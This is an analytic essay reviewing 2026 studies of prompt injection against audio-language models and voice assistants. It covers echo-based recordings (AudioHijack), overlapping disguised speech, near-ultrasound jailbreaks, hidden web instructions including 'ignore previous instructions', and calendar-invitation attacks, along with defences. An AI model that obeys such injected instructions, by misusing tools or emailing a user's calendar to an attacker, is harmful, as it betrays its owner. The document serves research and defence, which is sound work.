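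### Instructions inside a recording

Some newer models process sound directly, without first turning it into text, which gives an attacker a new place to hide an instruction. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who gives an assistant a recording, perhaps to transcribe a meeting or identify a song. The attacker has altered the recording but does not know what the user will ask.

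Their method, AudioHijack, makes the model begin its answer with text the attacker has chosen, such as a request to send an email. The model then acts on that text as if it were a genuine instruction. The researchers computed how small changes in the sound would affect the model's output and adjusted the recording accordingly over 2,000 or 3,000 rounds. They trained each recording on 100 user requests so that it would work whatever the user said, and rewarded changes that drew the model's attention away from the request and towards the recording.

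Earlier attacks usually added a faint noise *δ* to the original sound *x*, giving *x* + *δ*. AudioHijack instead passes the recording through an artificial echo *h*, giving

*x* ∗ *h*,

where ∗ stands for convolution, the operation that blends a sound with its own delayed copies. The echo lasts a fifth of a second, and the researchers adjust its shape until the model misbehaves. A listener hears something like a recording made in a slightly reverberant room.

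Chen and colleagues tested 13 models whose inner workings are public. They ran 13,000 trials of misbehaviour that didn't involve tools, such as refusing requests or passing on a phishing link, using requests that had not been used to develop the attack. The attack largely failed on SpeechGPT, but its average success rate across models was between 84% and 94%, depending on the type of misbehaviour. Three of the models could also use tools. Recordings meant to make them search the web, download a file, or read the calendar and email its contents to the attacker had average success rates of 79% to 96%.

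The researchers then tried the same attack on commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral, a French AI company, by sending the recordings to the companies' online services. The attack caused tool misuse in 58% of trials on Microsoft's model and in 65% and 41% on Mistral's two. They used only recordings that had already worked on a similar public model, but a real attacker could do the same. They also assumed, more generously, that the attacker knows which tools the assistant has, since they gave the public and commercial models the same tool definitions.

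Chen and colleagues state that they did not examine integrated platforms or devices. They fed their recordings into the models as data instead of playing them across a room, which matters because the doctored music that Wang and colleagues tested stopped working once it had to travel through the air. The press described a broader attack. Futurism's *The Quiet Place* describes a hypothetical background video or podcast that takes over a smart speaker through sounds people cannot hear, and the summary in the OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026) also mentions smart speakers.

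The word "inaudible" also goes further than the evidence. People may well fail to notice anything wrong, but the experiments involved no human listeners. The researchers relied on acoustic measurements that compared the altered recording with an echoing version of the original, so the echo itself did not count as a difference.

### Speaking over the user

An attacker who cannot tamper with a recording can talk at the same time as the user. For *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 pairs of requests, one harmless and one malicious, and turned them into computer-generated speech. They disguised the malicious speech in ten ways and laid it over the user's. Many of the disguised commands opened with a phrase such as "Task updated, execute now" to make the model treat what followed as the latest instruction.

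The researchers gave the mixtures to 11 models in a sandbox, a closed test environment with more than 50 simulated tools. On average, the models followed the malicious request in 49% of trials, ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Commands in a foreign language worked in 72% of trials and whispered ones in 6%. Ultrasonic commands worked most often, at 82%, but the researchers mixed the audio on a computer, and ultrasound depends heavily on how a real microphone responds.

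Liu and colleagues suggest that better models may be more vulnerable because they hear more. The weakest model, Flash-Lite, was also the hardest to hijack. It carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when nobody interfered, against 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. But Qwen3-Omni-Flash handled ordinary requests as well as Gemini 3 Pro did, at 93.5%, and followed hidden requests only 45% of the time. Companies can apparently make a model better at ordinary requests without making it as easy to hijack as Gemini 3 Pro.

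The foreign-language attack is the most practical of the ten for a criminal with ordinary equipment. Bystanders hear someone speaking another language and have no reason to think it is an order to a phone. In physical tests the attack sometimes worked at distances of two to five metres, whereas inaudible commands weakened faster with distance. Liu and colleagues also used human volunteers to test selected attacks on the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent, and concluded that the attacks were effective and hard to notice. They reported the findings to the companies concerned.

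Another project, *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), sent long spoken prompts through the air at 17 to 22 kilohertz, using ordinary loudspeakers and microphones, and tested both commercial and open models. The results suggest that an attacker could deliver instructions much longer than the brief commands of earlier work. But the prompts were jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce material its developer has forbidden, so the results do not establish that an attacker could use the method to spend an owner's money or open a door.

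The table separates tests on products from tests on models.

| Study | Hidden in | Target | Did the attack travel through the air? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nassi and colleagues (2025) | Invitations, emails, shared files | Gemini on the web and on phones, and Google Assistant | No sound needed | Worked on the researchers' accounts, no rate |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Recordings the user submits | 13 public models and 3 commercial ones | No | Tool misuse 79% to 96% on public models, 41% to 65% on commercial ones |
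| Liu and colleagues (2026), main test | Speech over the user's | 11 models in a sandbox | No | 27% to 69%, depending on the model |
| Liu and colleagues (2026), phone test | Speech over the user's | Doubao AI Smartphone | Yes | Selected attacks worked |
| *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) | Near-ultrasound | Commercial and public models | Yes | Carried jailbreak prompts |

Only the Doubao test used a commercially available product, played sound to it through the air and instructed it to act against its owner. A thief in the street would need all three. None of the audio studies in the table tested Alexa+ or a Google speaker in a home.

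### Hidden instructions on the public web

Laboratory success is weak evidence of what people are doing outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague, 2026) reports a search for hidden instructions on the open web. The search covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which amounted to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The researchers looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches in groups and by hand to remove tutorials and news articles about such attacks.

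The archive contained 12,075 confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

Most had nothing to do with stealing from anyone. The researchers sorted the instructions by apparent aim, and one instruction could have several.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Typical content |
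|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers, write nonsense |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | Do not reuse this profile or train on this text |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include this word in your reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Improving somebody's reputation | 1,521 | Recommend this product, give a positive review |
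| Extracting secrets | 13 | Reveal your hidden instructions |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive, but that label may not always fit. Nearly four-fifths of all the instructions came from the site's own operator, and the most common targets were programs that copy web pages in bulk. An owner who tells such a program to return random numbers may just want it to stop visiting. The clearest hostile examples are the 13 attempts to extract secrets, fewer than one in 1,000 instructions, and the 157 instructions to run destructive commands, such as deleting a database.

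The study also tested whether the instructions work. In 5,200 trials, 13 models had to summarise web pages containing injected text. Smaller models followed the injected instruction in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, so that a model could tell a heading from a hidden comment, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These were controlled trials, and Khodayari and colleagues did not trace what happened to real systems that visited the pages, so the study does not show whether anyone was harmed.

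The instructions on these pages targeted data scrapers, search engines, customer-support agents, recruitment software and agents that carry out tasks. Voice assistants were not a separate group, though one that carries out tasks could fall into the last group. Nobody seems to have written the pages with smart speakers in mind.

A web archive would not capture the calendar attack, however, because invitations and emails go to private accounts that crawlers cannot read. Only companies such as Google and Amazon could count hidden instructions there. The phrase search also favours crude wording, so it might have missed some of Nassi and colleagues' invitations, which imitated Gemini's own formatting and told it that the user had asked for a new role.

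### A million invitations

Attackers who use written instructions don't have to approach each home, which was the largest obstacle that kept earlier attacks small. Nassi and colleagues call the extra effort of attacking another person negligible, because the attacker only has to send another invitation. They also expect "untargeted attacks", in which someone puts a hidden instruction in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps and waits for assistants to read it out to people looking for dinner.

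Anyone who can send a million calendar invitations can also send a million phishing emails, so the new attack has to earn more than phishing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of the invitations land in a calendar and 5% of those recipients ask their assistant about their events in time. If the assistant follows the instruction in the invitation in 1% of those cases, the user approves the action in 20% of the cases where it does, and each success brings in $100, the criminal has 30 victims and $3,000.

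The earlier estimate for a million phishing emails was about $11,000. The invitations would match that if the assistant followed nearly 4% of the hidden instructions instead of 1%. In the web experiments, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 8%, depending on the model and how it received the text. Whether this crime is more lucrative than phishing could therefore depend on how well a vendor's filter works in a given month.

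The gain per victim matters just as much, and it should rise. An assistant with a saved card, a travel-booking partner and access to the owner's mail can commit the owner to a large payment or forward a password-reset message, whereas one that could only play music had little to steal. A thief still has to turn a booking into cash, and a hotel reservation in somebody else's name is hard to sell. Stealing private information avoids this step, since an email containing the victim's calendar, like the one Chen and colleagues made models send, gives the attacker the whole benefit at once.

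Distance also affects who notices an attack. The calendar attack needs the victim to be talking to Gemini, but the victim may be far from its effects. Someone who thanks Gemini on a phone at work does not hear the window open at home, and Nassi and colleagues estimate that a traveller might take hours or days to discover that the boiler was on. With assistants that work through a task in the background, the user may not be in a conversation at all when an attack starts. Nassi and colleagues warn that systems that process incoming messages automatically, such as Apple's notification summaries, might let an instruction take effect before the user does anything.

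A written instruction leaves better evidence than a sound. An ultrasonic command is lost once its recording is gone, but a malicious invitation stays in the calendar and shows which account sent it. The privacy dashboard described by BGR lists smart-home activity as well as spoken requests. A victim or investigator who thought of looking could match the time a window opened with the invitation that caused it, and a company that found one such invitation could search for copies in other accounts.

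### Asking the user first

Google's main safeguard is to ask the user to confirm a risky action. Spoken confirmation did not stop Esposito's attack on an Echo, but it should work better against written instructions, which give the attacker no way to say "yes" aloud.

The trigger words in the invitations show that the design of the confirmation question matters. A user who says "sure" after hearing a list of meetings has not approved any action. To confirm safely, the assistant has to name the action in its question and accept only an answer to that question. Nassi and colleagues also recommend a countdown with a cancel button, a notice after each action and a way to undo it.

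There is a little experimental evidence that asking the user for confirmation helps prevent attacks. One of Mistral's public models often asked before it sent an email. The attack that read the calendar and sent its contents succeeded 59% of the time against that model, compared with 83% and 95% against the other two. Chen and colleagues counted the attack as failed if the model stopped to ask, but in a real home some users would have said yes.

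The most important missing number is how often people approve a request that they did not make. Neither Google's statement nor the experiments on newer assistants provides it. If a household approved five genuine requests a day and received one malicious request a year, it would see 1,825 genuine requests for every malicious one, and approving without thinking would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

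Asking for approval is most useful when the action is unrelated to the user's request. Someone who has just asked about meetings will probably be surprised by "Shall I open the window?" Approval helps much less when the attacker changes a detail of something the user did request. Someone who asks for a hotel near the beach expects to approve one, and cannot easily tell that a sentence hidden in a hotel's web page put that hotel at the top of the list.

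Filters don't rely on the user paying attention, but they miss some attacks and wrongly flag some normal answers. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to check its own answers for signs of hijacking, it caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. A detector that measured the model's internal attention to the recording compared with the user caught 93%. When the researchers altered the attack to draw less of the model's attention and evade this detector, the detection rate fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by less than ten percentage points.

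Liu and colleagues built a filter for overlapping speech. It separates the voices, checks whether they belong to the same person and blocks the request if the second voice contains a command. Averaged over the ten disguises, it cut the attacks' success rate from 49% to about 14%. It rarely blocked harmless requests in the noise of a street, a bus or a park, but it blocked 14% of them in cafeteria noise and 35% in the noise of a small meeting room with several people talking. A kitchen with a family and a television may sound more like the meeting room, in which case a vendor would have to loosen the filter there or ask for another confirmation.

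### Whether the scarcity will last

People who expect attacks to become common have good reasons. Nassi and colleagues wrote their instructions in plain English and needed no special equipment or knowledge of how the model worked. The profit condition, which excluded most attacks on individual homes, is much easier to meet when a message costs almost nothing to send. Vendors are also connecting assistants to payments and travel faster than outside researchers can test them. The published attack on Gemini's home controls dates from early 2025, and Alexa+ gained its holiday bookings in October 2026.

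One reason to expect attacks to remain scarce is that vendors can change an assistant's software remotely. Google changed Gemini's behaviour for every user within months, whereas nobody can recall the microphones that respond to ultrasound. An attack that works today may therefore stop working without warning, which is a risk for a criminal who builds a business on it. Phishing, by contrast, has remained profitable for decades. Web data also support this expectation. By October 2025, thousands of pages contained hidden instructions for AI systems, but the people who used them were mostly site owners trying to keep machines out.

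Both sides could be right about different crimes. Theft through an agentic assistant would produce card disputes and refund requests, and vendors would have strong reasons to block the attack quickly. Manipulating what the assistant recommends is easier to attempt and harder to recognise. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 instructions promoting some content or product, 80 times as many as those meant to extract secrets, so this commercial motive already exists on the web.

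If a hotel hides such an instruction and Alexa+ books a room there, the device's owner still gets a hotel room, as he asked. This counts as a command attack if he would have refused the booking had he known how the assistant chose it. He will probably never find out, and because he got a room, he has no reason to complain to Amazon or the police.
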